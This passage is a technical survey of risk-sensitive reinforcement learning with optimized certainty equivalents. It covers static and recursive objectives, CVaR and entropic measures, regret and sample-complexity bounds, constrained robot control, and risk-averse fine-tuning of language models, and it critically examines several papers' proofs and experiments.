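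A second method uses policy gradients, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its value. These algorithms have no built-in exploration, so each training episode starts from a budget drawn at random from a finite set. The regret bound is multiplied by the number of budgets, because an error that is small on average over budgets may be concentrated on the one that matters. For natural policy gradient with exact values, the total regret stays bounded however long training lasts.

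The largest b + V(b) under the current policy is a lower bound on that policy's OCE. Wang and colleagues also give a theorem that this bound never falls by more than the estimation error allows, but the theorem assumes only that the average value over starting budgets keeps improving. This assumption is too weak, because the average can rise while the value from the best budget falls. Natural policy gradient with exact values avoids this problem, because its updates never lower the value from any starting point.

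### Experiments on the two-step problem

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on the two-step process with six objectives and ten runs each. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals, along with the best memoryless values they reported.

| Objective | Optimistic method | Policy gradient | Best memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.25 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.08 | 0.5 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 1.12 ± 0.03 | 1.12 ± 0.03 | 1.0 |
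| Mean − variance | 1.07 ± 0.01 | 1.06 ± 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Mean − 2 × variance | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Entropic, a = 1 | 1.25 ± 0.01 | 1.23 ± 0.03 | 1.25 |
| Entropic, a = 2 | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.91 |

Both methods do better than any memoryless policy on CVaR and match the best one on entropic risk, where memory has no value.

The mean-variance rows overstate the benefit of memory because their memoryless values, 0.95 and 0.5, come from the formula E[X] − c Var(X), which differs from the OCE when some outcome lies too far above the mean. Always taking the risky action gives such a gamble, the same one as in the earlier mean-variance example. Its OCE is 1.0375 at c = 1 and 0.75 at c = 2. The best policy with memory has no such outcome, so its values of 1.066 and 0.820 are the same under both criteria. Memory is therefore worth 0.03 and 0.07 under the OCE, compared with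 0.11 and 0.32 under the formula. At c = 2, the best memoryless policy also depends on the criterion, since the formula favors always playing safe and the OCE favors always taking the risky action.

The paper also reports training neural networks for CVaR at 0.25 with three standard policy-gradient methods, using five runs each. All three methods first leveled off at the CVaR of a memoryless policy after about 2,000 steps, and reached 0.75 only after about 8,000. A policy that ignores the budget is evidently easier to find, and someone who stopped training at the plateau might conclude that the budget was useless.

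Training was unstable and often diverged when the policy network received the budget as a plain number, so the researchers gave each possible budget its own input. They also added a penalty to keep the policy from becoming nearly deterministic too early, because the gradients vanish when it does. Separate inputs are practical only if there are few possible budgets, and this problem has a single real decision. The experiments confirm the theory but give little evidence of how the method would do with long horizons and continuous rewards.

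### Limits on the risk of single rewards

A designer often wants an agent to maximize one quantity while limiting the risk of another. For example, a robot might need to cover as much ground as possible while limiting its speed. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use an OCE in both the objective and the constraints. They apply the OCE to the reward of a single step instead of the total, which avoids the need for memory.

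The objective is the OCE of X divided by 1 − γ, where X is the reward at a random step t, drawn with probability (1 − γ)γ^t. Equivalently, the agent chooses b and a policy to maximize the expected discounted sum of b + u(r − b), where r is the reward at each step. For a fixed b, this is an ordinary discounted problem with b + u(r − b) as the reward. Because b stays constant during the episode, the state needs no extra variable.

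This measure quantifies something different from the OCE of the total reward. Suppose an episode has two equally weighted steps and the measure is CVaR at 0.5.

| Rewards in the two steps | CVaR of the total | CVaR of a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1, then 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A fair coin decides: 1 and 1, or 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.5, then 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The single-step measure assigns the same value to a sure total of 1 and a gamble between 2 and 0, but it penalizes rewards that vary over time even when their total is certain. It suits harms that cause immediate damage, like excessive speed, but is a poor fit for an investor, who cares about the total.

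The algorithm gives each constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. With the multipliers and budgets fixed, the objective and the constraints combine into a single altered reward, which any standard learning algorithm can maximize. The outer loop then raises the multipliers of violated constraints, lowers the others, and moves the budgets in the direction that improves the combined objective.

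Lee and colleagues prove that Lagrange multipliers recover the solution of the constrained problem if, for all budgets in a region around the best ones, some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. Without this condition, the answer is only approximate. No one knows the region in advance, so in practice the algorithm searches all budgets and relies on a good starting point. The convergence theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes in the budgets no longer help, and with noisy gradients the number of iterations can grow like 1/ε⁸ for accuracy ε. Every iteration requires a nearly optimal policy for the current multipliers, which the paper lists as a limitation.

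The experiments used simulated robots from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with random noise added to every action. In four navigation tasks, the baseline was ordinary, unconstrained PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used policy-gradient method). Costs are counts of rule violations, and all figures are averages over the last ten episodes.

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, constrained | Reward, PPO | Reward, constrained |
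|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The method eliminated the violations, and the loss of reward ranged from 89% in Button to none in Push, where the constrained agent earned more. These results do not isolate the effect of the risk measure, because the table does not include a risk-neutral constraint with a stricter threshold, which would have the same effect on these tasks. The navigation cost is either 0 or 1 at each step, so if violations occur in a fraction p ≤ β of steps, the mean of the worst fraction β of costs is p/β. Limiting that mean to c is the same as limiting the average cost to βc.

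Speed is a better test because it varies continuously. In that test, the learned budget settled at the matching quantile of the trained robot's speeds, as CVaR theory predicts, and rewards became steadier as training progressed. Training took between 5 and 18 million steps, and the researchers had to tune the step sizes for prices and budgets.

### Training language models on their worst outputs

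A static objective suits language models. The model writes a reply token by token, and a separate reward model scores the finished text. The state is the text so far, which contains the whole history, so the policy doesn't need a budget added to its state.

The usual method for fine-tuning language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), maximizes the average score minus a penalty for differing from a reference model, so good replies can compensate for a few terrible ones. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with CVaR. In each training step, the model answers a batch of prompts, and the algorithm updates it using only the replies with the lowest scores.

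If training started with only the worst replies, the model would have few successes to learn from. So the model first goes through ordinary supervised training on positive examples, and the algorithm then narrows the selection gradually. For a batch of 100 and a target level of 0.2, the algorithm uses all 100 replies for the first iterations, then fewer and fewer until it keeps only the worst 20.

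The researchers tested models on three tasks: finishing a film review positively, continuing online comments without toxicity, and continuing web text without toxicity. The main model was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The table shows average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, where higher is better, with standard deviations over three training runs where available. Quark is an earlier method for unlearning unwanted behavior, applied here to a larger GPT-2.

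| Method | Film reviews | Comments (Jigsaw) | Web text (RealToxicityPrompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without tuning | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Supervised training only | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| RLHF | −1.16 (0.37) | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.56 (0.08) |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 (0.51) | 2.06 (0.06) | 2.83 (0.05) |

On the two toxicity tasks, the gain over RLHF is several times the variation between runs. On film reviews, the gain is likely but not certain, because there were only three runs and their results varied widely. A single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J gave −1.11, against −1.51 for RLHF, but it covered only 70% of the training data before reaching a 24-hour limit.

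The gains came with a small loss of fluency. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely ordinary good text is under the model, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on film reviews, and lower risk levels raised it further. Chaudhary and colleagues also report that their model beats RLHF across all prompts, including the easy ones. This is odd because RLHF maximizes average reward, so it should do better on average. Part of the improvement may therefore come from moving further from the reference model, as the higher perplexity also suggests, rather than from risk aversion.

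A continuation can score well for positive sentiment even if it contradicts the prompt. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and ends with "The acting". The risk-averse model continues "was fantastic and I loved", which contradicts the prompt but gets a much better score than the RLHF model's continuation. The paper acknowledges that it did not test question answering and that results may differ in other domains and languages.

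The algorithm also ranks replies across a batch of different prompts, so the reported tail consists of difficult prompts, where most replies are bad, rather than unlikely replies. Suppose one prompt always scores −1 and another always scores +1. CVaR at 0.5 is −1 if the agent pools the scores, but 0 if it measures CVaR for each prompt and then averages. Only the per-prompt calculation targets rare bad replies to ordinary prompts.

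### One model for many risk levels

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the separate calculation and gives the model the level of CVaR as an input alongside the prompt. Training draws the level at random, so one model can work for both a medical adviser and a creative writing assistant, which call for different degrees of caution. The earlier method needs a new model for each level.

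A small second network predicts the budget b for each prompt and level. Training adjusts b with the rule for estimating a quantile from a stream of samples, using several replies to each prompt. The language model is trained on the reward b − max(b − score, 0)/level, so a reply that scores above b gets the same reward as one that scores exactly b.

Asking for a risk level in the prompt gave little control. The researchers got better results by adding a few sets of adjustable weights to the model's attention layers, with a small network that blends them according to the level. This increased parameters by 1% and training time by 8%. They trained the model on the levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it on the levels between them. The table gives the CVaR at each test level on a safety task, where a cost model rates how harmful each reply is and higher scores are better. The standard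 deviations over five runs are about 0.2.

| Model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all levels | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Separate risk-averse RLHF model for each test level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at 0.1 only | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at 0.9 only | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Blending the outputs of two fixed models | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |
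| Risk level in the prompt, no training | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |

The single adjustable model performs nearly as well as separate models for each level. The fixed model at 0.1 also comes close, trailing the separate models by at most 0.1 at every level. The cautious setting therefore loses almost no performance on this task, and an adjustable level adds little. The film review task does show a trade-off, where the fixed model at 0.1 reaches 0.79 at test level 0.8 and the adjustable model reaches 0.90, but the variation between runs is 0.2 or more.

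Because the scores come from the same kind of model that supplied the training reward, Liu and colleagues also used a different language model to rate the safety of replies. On the safety task, the separate models won 52% to 56% of comparisons with the adjustable one, and the best of the five fixed models won 41% to 47%. On the other two tasks, the best fixed model and the adjustable one were about even. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, with further tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

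A theorem in the paper bounds the loss at levels not used in training by 2Lh plus the error at the trained levels, where h is the gap between neighboring levels and L is at least the range of scores divided by the smallest level. The experiments use a smallest level of 0.1 and gaps of 0.2, which makes 2Lh at least four times the range of scores, so the bound is too loose to be useful there. The evidence that the model handles levels it has not seen comes from the results in the table.

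There is still no settled way to choose the level for a given use, though the paper suggests learning it from people's observed choices. An adjustable level can also be misused, since anyone who can raise it can make the model less careful. Liu and colleagues recommend that deployers restrict it to a tested range and record the settings people choose.

Both papers aim at rare but severe outputs, but CVaR at level 0.1 covers the worst tenth of replies, which are not especially rare. A harmful reply that appears once in 10,000 samples lowers CVaR at this level by at most a thousandth of its harm. A lower level would give the reply more weight, but training batches would still almost never contain it.

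## Agents that measure risk at every step

An agent can do without the budget variable if it measures risk one step at a time. The recursive objective keeps the form of the Bellman equation and puts an OCE where the average was. With a horizon of H steps,

V_h(s) = max over d of ( r_h(s, d) + OCE(V_{h+1}(s′)) ), with V_{H+1} = 0.

Here d is an action, because a stands for risk aversion in this section, and s′ is the random next state. For a process that runs forever with discount factor γ,

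V(s) = max over d of ( r(s, d) + γ OCE(V(s′)) ).

Random rewards fit this form if the next state records them.

### Why the agent needs no memory

At the last step, the rewards already collected are a known amount, which by cash invariance adds the same to the value of every action, so the best action depends only on the current state. One step earlier, by monotonicity, raising the value of any next state never lowers the OCE, so the agent loses nothing by planning to act as well as possible from every state it might reach. Repeating the argument back to the first step gives one deterministic, memoryless policy that is best from every state. With discounting, the recursion is a contraction, so repeated passes converge to a single solution, as the section on Lipschitz constants showed. The same policy is then optimal at every step.

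Such a plan is time-consistent, meaning that an agent that reconsiders it later with the same objective has no reason to change it. Static objectives generally lack this property. In the two-step process of the previous section, the best static policy for CVaR at 0.25 takes the risky action after a first reward of 0. But if the agent applies CVaR again after receiving the 0, it prefers the safe action, contrary to the plan. The recursive agent always takes the safe action, which keeps its plan consistent, but in this example its total reward has a lower CVaR and mean than the static policy's.

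### Caution that compounds

Suppose an agent flips ten fair coins in a row, each paying 1 or 0, and uses CVaR at 0.5. The static value is the mean of the worst half of totals, about 3.77. The recursive value is 0, because each flip has a CVaR of 0 and the recursion adds these values. A recursive agent would take a sure 0.01 over all ten flips, although the chance of winning nothing is only 1 in 1,024.

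The dual form explains the gap between the static and recursive measures. For a coherent OCE, the recursion is the Bellman equation of a process whose transition probabilities are the worst allowed at every step. Xu and colleagues credit this connection to Bäuerle and Glauner. CVaR at 0.5 allows any probability to double. The static measure can double the probability of ten tails only once, from 1/1,024 to 1/512, but the recursive measure doubles it at each of the ten steps, which raises it to 1.

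The recursive objective does not always produce more conservative actions, though Xu and colleagues say it tends to. Suppose a fair coin decides between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise. Under CVaR at 0.25, the static value is 4, because the worst quarter of outcomes consists of the zeros, with total probability 5%, and 5s for the remaining 20%. The recursive objective first evaluates the gamble on its own, which has a CVaR of 6. Since 6 is better than the sure 5, the worst quarter at the coin flip contains only 5s, and the recursive value is 5. The possible zero does not affect this value. If offered a sure 4.5 instead of the coin flip, the static agent would take it and the recursive agent would not.

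The value also depends on when the agent learns things, even if it cannot act on the information. Take the gamble from the entropic section that gives 10 on heads and otherwise leads to a second toss for 1 or 0. Under CVaR at 0.75, it is worth 3.667 if the agent learns the result all at once and 3.556 if it learns it toss by toss, so the agent would give up as much as 0.111 to avoid learning the first toss early. With u(t) = log(1 + t), the gamble is worth more if the agent learns the result toss by toss. Economists have long studied recursive utilities that depend on timing in this way, and Xu and colleagues point out that the recursive OCE is a special case of one such class with an axiomatic foundation.

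### The exponential Bellman equation

For the entropic measure without discounting, the recursive and static objectives are the same. To see this, write W_h(s) = e^{−aV_h(s)}, which falls as the value rises. Exponentiating both sides of the recursion gives

W_h(s) = min over d of ( e^{−a r_h(s, d)} × E[W_{h+1}(s′)] ), with W_{H+1} = 1.

This is the exponential Bellman equation. If we fix a policy and substitute the equation into itself step by step, the rewards add up in the exponent, and W_1 becomes the average of e^{−a × total reward}. Taking the logarithm and dividing by −a gives the entropic value of the total reward. Yingjie Fei and colleagues later used this form of Howard and Matheson's objective to improve regret bounds.

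The equation also shows that memory has no value, because past rewards only multiply W by a positive number, which cannot change which action gives the minimum. In the two-step process with a = 1, the average of e^{−reward} in the second state is 0.417 for the risky action and 0.607 for the safe one, so the agent takes the risky action whatever the first reward was. Multiplying 0.417 by the first reward's factor of 0.684 gives 0.285, and −log 0.285 ≈ 1.25 is the best entropic value found in the previous section's experiments.

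Liang and Luo prove the general principle from cash invariance and the independence axiom. If another continuation were better from a state the agent can reach, then by independence, switching to it would improve the mixture of all continuations, so the original policy would not have been optimal.

A recursive OCE is time-consistent for every u, but only because the recursion defines the agent's objective. Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem shows that if the value must also depend only on the distribution of the total reward, the only choices are the entropic measures and their limits. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) cites a related 2023 result by Marthe and colleagues, which singles out the entropic family among utility-based measures that allow dynamic programming.

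### What discounting changes

Discounting makes the two entropic objectives differ. A static agent applies the measure with risk aversion a to r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, so the stakes of a bet at step t are multiplied by γ^t. By the scaling rule for a, this has the same effect on the agent's choices as lowering its risk aversion for that bet to aγ^t, which falls towards zero as t grows.

The recursive agent uses the same risk aversion a at every step. Suppose a = 1 and γ = 0.9, and at each step both agents can take an even chance of winning 2 or losing 1. Both refuse the bet at step 0. The recursive agent keeps refusing it, but the static agent plans to accept it from step 7 onwards, and by step 50 its risk aversion is 0.005, so it is almost risk-neutral.

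The static agent's policy depends on the time step but still not on past rewards. If the agent restarted its count at step 7 and applied the original objective to the remaining rewards, it would refuse the bet it had planned to accept. The entropic measure itself is still consistent. The agent stays consistent if it keeps counting steps from the original start, but not if it always uses the same a for rewards in current units.

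The recursive form also applies the discount factor γ after the risk measure, which makes it somewhat more cautious. For a fair coin that pays 1 or 0 at the next step, with γ = 0.9 and risk aversion a = 1, γ times the entropic value is 0.342, while the entropic value of the discounted payoff is 0.352. In general, γ times the entropic value of X at risk aversion a equals the entropic value of γX at the higher risk aversion a/γ.

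### Learning by optimism

In OCE-VI, a value iteration algorithm by Xu and colleagues, an agent acts for K episodes of H steps in a process with S states and A actions. It knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but not the transition probabilities.

1. For each step, state and action, it counts its earlier visits, n, and estimates the next-state probabilities by the observed frequencies.
2. Starting from the last step, it computes for each action the reward, plus the OCE of the next state's estimated value under those frequencies, plus a bonus. It caps the result at H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay.
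3. It gives actions that it has never tried the full cap.
4. It takes the highest result in each state as that state's value.

The agent then plays the episode with the policy that picks the highest-valued actions, and updates the counts.

The bonus at step h is

|u(−(H − h))| × √( 2 log(SAHK/δ) / n ),

where δ is the failure probability allowed in the confidence bounds. The factor |u(−(H − h))| is the probability constant for the range of possible next-state values, so with high probability the estimated values are never too low. At the last step the bonus is zero, because nothing follows.

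More risk-averse agents therefore get larger bonuses. A bonus makes little-tried actions more attractive, but the increase only compensates for the larger possible error in these agents' estimates. Large bonuses can seriously hinder learning. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.1, the first-step bonus exceeds 9, the largest possible value of the steps that follow, until the agent has tried an action about 35 times under the mean and 3,500 times under CVaR at 0.1. Under the entropic measure with a = 1, this takes 29 million tries, far more than the number of episodes.

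### Where the exponential factors in the regret come from

Up to constants and logarithms, Xu and colleagues bound the regret by S√(AK) times the sum over h of

|u(−(H − h))| × √( u′(−(H − 1)) × u′(−(H − 2)) × … × u′(−(H − h + 1)) ).

The slopes come from the dual form, where they act as multipliers on the true probabilities. The gap between the estimated and the true value at one step is at most a multiple of the bonus plus the average gap at the next step under the least favourable probabilities. Over several steps the slopes form a product, and the proof must limit its size. Because the product averages 1 under the true probabilities, Xu and colleagues can keep only the square root of its largest possible value. Liang and Luo's 2023 bound for general Lipschitz risk measures contains the whole product. For CVaR at 0.1 with H = 10, the largest term in the sum is 10^5 with the square root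 and would be 10^9 without it.

Even so, the upper bound grows exponentially with the horizon H for every risk measure except the mean. It grows like τ^{−H/2} for CVaR and like (1 + 2cH)^{(H−1)/2} for mean-variance. The paper's lower bounds for these two measures, about H√(SAHK/τ) and (H + cH²/4)√(SAHK), do not grow exponentially. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the way they linearize the OCE in the proof.

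But for CVaR, the upper bound is closer to the truth. Suppose τ = 0.1 and H = 10. At each of the first eight steps, whatever the agent does, it moves with probability 0.9 to a safe state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and with probability 0.1 to the next state of a chain that gives no reward. At the end of the chain, it chooses between two actions with slightly different chances of a final reward. At each step, recursive CVaR counts only the worst tenth of outcomes, which is always the chain. The value at the start therefore equals the value at the end of the chain, so a wrong choice there lowers the value at the start by the full difference in every episode. But the agent reaches that choice only once in 100 million episodes on average, so finding out which action is better takes an enormous number of episodes.

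The regret on this chain is at least of order τ^{−(H−1)/2}√K once K is large, so an agent that learns by acting under recursive CVaR cannot avoid a factor exponential in H. This is consistent with a 2022 lower bound by Yihan Du and colleagues, which depends on the smallest probability of visiting a state. Mean-variance with c = 1 has a similar chain, in which the agent continues with probability 1/5 and the safe state is always worth 2.5 more than the chain state. All of the reweighted probability then falls on the chain, so the regret grows at least like 5^{H/2}.

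For the entropic measure, the bound contains e^{aH²/4}, and this factor does come from the proof. The multipliers cannot all be large on the same path. At each step, the multiplier is e^{−aV_{h+1}(s′)} divided by its average, and by the exponential Bellman equation that average is e^{−a(V_h(s) − r_h)}. When we multiply these over a whole path, the intermediate values cancel and the product is

e^{a(V_1 − total reward)},

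which is at most e^{aH}. Using this limit in the proof would replace e^{aH²/4} with e^{aH/2}.

Published bounds improved in a similar way. According to Liang and Luo, Fei and colleagues' first regret bound, from 2020, contained an extra factor of e^{aH²}. The same group removed it in 2021 by working with the exponentials directly and making the bonus shrink over the episode as well as with more visits. Liang and Luo matched the improved bound with algorithms that estimate the whole distribution of the return. The table shows the exponential parts of these bounds for a risk-averse agent. Of the two columns on the right, one has aH = 10 and the other has aH = 1, so the agent cares much more about risk over the whole episode in the first case.

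| Bound on the regret | Exponential factor | H = 10, a = 1 | H = 100, a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First upper bound (2020) | e^{aH² + aH} | 6 × 10^47 | 7 × 10^43 |
| OCE-VI (2023) | e^{aH²/4 + aH} | 1.6 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^11 |
| Improved upper bound (2021) | e^{aH} | 22,026 | 2.7 |
| Lower bound (2023) | e^{aH/3} | 28 | 1.4 |

With a = 0.01 and H = 100, the agent is only mildly risk-averse, and the large numbers in the first two rows do not measure the difficulty of its problem. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, OCE-VI outperformed the 2021 algorithms on randomly generated processes, although its guarantee is much worse.

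Correct lower bounds took longer to prove. Liang and Luo found errors in the proof of the 2020 lower bound and proved a corrected bound with the factor e^{|β|H/6}, but only for risk-seeking agents (β > 0 in their notation). Xu and colleagues proved the lower bound in the table, which covers the risk-averse case.

Essakine and Vernade instead count the episodes an agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best. Converting the best regret bounds directly gives a number proportional to e^{2aH}. Their algorithm reduces this factor to about e^{aG}, where G is the largest total reward possible in one episode, and they prove a lower bound with the same exponential factor. G can be far smaller than H. If a robot acts for 100 steps and can receive only a single reward of 1 at the end, then e^{aG} is e and e^{aH} is e^{100} when a = 1.

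The lower bound uses processes in which the best action leads to a good state slightly more often than the others, and the chance of missing the good state is about e^{−aH}. The agent must see this rare failure many times before it can tell the actions apart. An algorithm with very low regret would also find a good policy quickly, so the same result implies a regret of at least order e^{aG/2}√K, for large K. It is uncertain whether the true exponent for regret is closer to aH/2 or to aH.

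### Learning from a simulator

An agent with a simulator can go straight to the end of the CVaR chain. Mortensen and Talebi analyse the simplest method for this setting. It draws the same number of next states for every state and action, builds an estimated process from the frequencies, and runs the recursion on that process until the values settle. If u is finite everywhere, then up to constants and logarithms the method learns the optimal values to within ε from

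SA × u(−1/(1 − γ))² / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

draws. (If u is minus infinity somewhere, the impossibility theorem applies, unless the OCE is just the mean.) The theorem's logarithm omits the failure probability δ, evidently by mistake, because the inequality behind it contains log(2/δ).

Finding a good policy takes more draws than estimating values well. If the agent acts greedily on values that are off by up to ε, its policy can fall short of optimal by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 18ε at γ = 0.9. Guaranteeing a policy within ε of optimal then requires values 18 times as precise, and so 324 times as many draws.

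The table gives the resulting requirements for learning a policy as multiples of SA/ε², omitting constant and logarithmic factors. It uses γ = 0.9, τ = 0.1 and a = 1, and the last row assumes at least 100 states.

| Measure | General bound | At these values | Best specialized bound | At these values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/(1 − γ)^6 | 10^6 | 1/(1 − γ)^3 | 10^3 |
| CVaR | 1/((1 − γ)^6 τ²) | 10^8 | 1/((1 − γ)^4 τ²) | 10^6 |
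| Mean-variance, c = 1/2 | 1/(1 − γ)^8 | 10^8 | none | |
| Entropic | (e^{a/(1−γ)} − 1)² / (a(1 − γ)^5) | 5 × 10^13 | e^{a/(1−γ)} / (a²(1 − γ)^4) | 2 × 10^8 |

In the first row, for the mean, the general bound is a thousand times the best one at γ = 0.9. Mortensen and Talebi note that their method is already known to be optimal for the mean, so better proofs would lower the bound without any change to the algorithm.

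For the entropic measure, a more careful analysis has already closed the exponential gap between the upper and lower bounds. An earlier paper by the same two researchers gave an upper bound with the factor e^{2a/(1−γ)} and a lower bound with e^{a/(1−γ)}. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) analyses the same algorithm and reduces the upper factor to e^{a/(1−γ)}. At a = 1 and γ = 0.9, that lowers the bound on the number of draws by a factor of about 22,000. The remaining gap is polynomial in 1/(1 − γ).

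The extra exponential factor in the earlier bounds came from the inequality used to control the estimation error. As when estimating a single entropic value, using only the range of e^{−aV} squares the exponential, which using its variance avoids. Essakine and Vernade attribute the extra factor to this kind of looseness.

### A disputed lower bound for CVaR

With a simulator, CVaR has no exponential factor, and the open question is how the data requirement grows as τ shrinks. The best specialized upper bound contains 1/τ². An earlier lower bound contains only 1/τ, though it has the better dependence on the horizon. Mortensen and Talebi state a new lower bound,

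SA / (ε²(1 − γ)²τ²),

and conclude that 1/τ² is the correct dependence. The abstract of the Mortensen and Talebi paper in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* repeats the claim.

The proof does not support the bound for small τ. It uses two nearly identical processes that lead to a good or a bad state, with a failure probability of (1 − τ)/2, and it needs their values to differ. The paper's condition for this is that the failure probability be at most τ, which holds only if τ is at least 1/3. At τ = 0.1 the failure probability is 0.45, so the worst tenth of outcomes consists entirely of failures in both processes, and their values are identical. Setting the failure probability to τ instead would satisfy the condition, but the bound would then contain 1/τ.

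There is also reason to expect the number of samples needed to learn values to scale as 1/τ. The error in estimating a single CVaR from n samples is of order R/√(τn), by the variance argument in the section on estimation, and the recursion multiplies one-step errors by at most 1/(1 − γ). About SA/(ε²(1 − γ)^4τ) samples are therefore enough for small ε. If τ is below (1 − γ)², this is fewer than the claimed lower bound for any algorithm.

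### Learning from fixed data

An agent that learns from past records cannot test an action that looks promising only because there is little data about it. Offline algorithms therefore subtract a penalty for uncertainty, whereas OCE-VI adds a bonus. This pessimism is separate from risk aversion because the penalty accounts for the agent's limited knowledge of the process, while the OCE accounts for randomness in the process itself.

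How much data the agent needs depends on how well the records cover what the best policy would do. The usual measure is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the best policy visits a state and takes an action there to how often this happens in the records. If the people who produced the records visited each state as often as the best policy would, but chose the best action only 5% of the time, the ratio is 20.

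Good coverage in this sense is not always enough under a recursive objective. In the CVaR chain, records from the best policy itself have a ratio of 1, but the end of the chain determines the whole value, and a million episodes would almost certainly never reach it.

*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, from October 2026, studies the recursive and static objectives for general OCEs over a finite horizon. For the recursive objective, its algorithm applies pessimism to the step-by-step equation. For the static objective, it adds the budget to the state and must also control the error from rounding the budget. The paper proves upper and lower bounds for both, and extends the algorithms to large state spaces in which values are linear functions of known features. Bahrami and colleagues remark that its lower bound is hard to interpret,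 because it depends on an optimizer that itself depends on a choice of parameter.

Their own paper, from November 2026, covers discounted processes with the recursive entropic measure. The algorithm, ERM-VI-LCB, estimates the transition probabilities from the records and then repeats the recursion with two changes. It subtracts a penalty from the value of each action, and it replaces negative values with 0. An action with no records gets a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible value, so it never looks better than worthless. For other actions, the penalty shrinks roughly like

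(1/a) × √( (e^{a/(1−γ)} + e^{−a/(1−γ)} − 2) / n ),

where n is the number of records of that state and action, plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. The penalty uses the variance, so the exponential inside the square root appears once and not squared.

With 10 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and 100 million records in total, the algorithm treats an action as worthless until it has about 740,000 records of that action if a = 1, or about 1,500 if a = 0.1.

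The number of records that guarantees a policy within ε of the best is, for small ε and up to constants and logarithms,

SC × (e^{a/(1−γ)} + e^{−a/(1−γ)} − 2) / (d_min (1 − γ)² a² ε²).

Here C is a version of the coverage ratio that limits the weight of frequently visited states, and d_min is the share of time that the best policy spends in its least visited state. The lower bound has the same form but without d_min and with one fewer factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the exponential factor is unavoidable for fixed data too. An earlier offline bound for the risk-averse case contained the square of this factor, e^{2a/(1−γ)}, and required the data to cover many policies besides the best one. As a goes to 0, the lower bound becomes the known risk-neutral requirement, SC/(ε²(1 − γ)³).

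The factor 1/d_min makes the guarantee weak in many realistic processes. If the best policy spends a thousandth of its time in some state, the factor multiplies the bound by a thousand, and if the policy never visits some state, the bound is infinite. Bahrami and colleagues leave open whether the factor can be removed. The analysis also assumes that each record is a single transition drawn independently, but real records usually come as whole episodes whose steps depend on one another.
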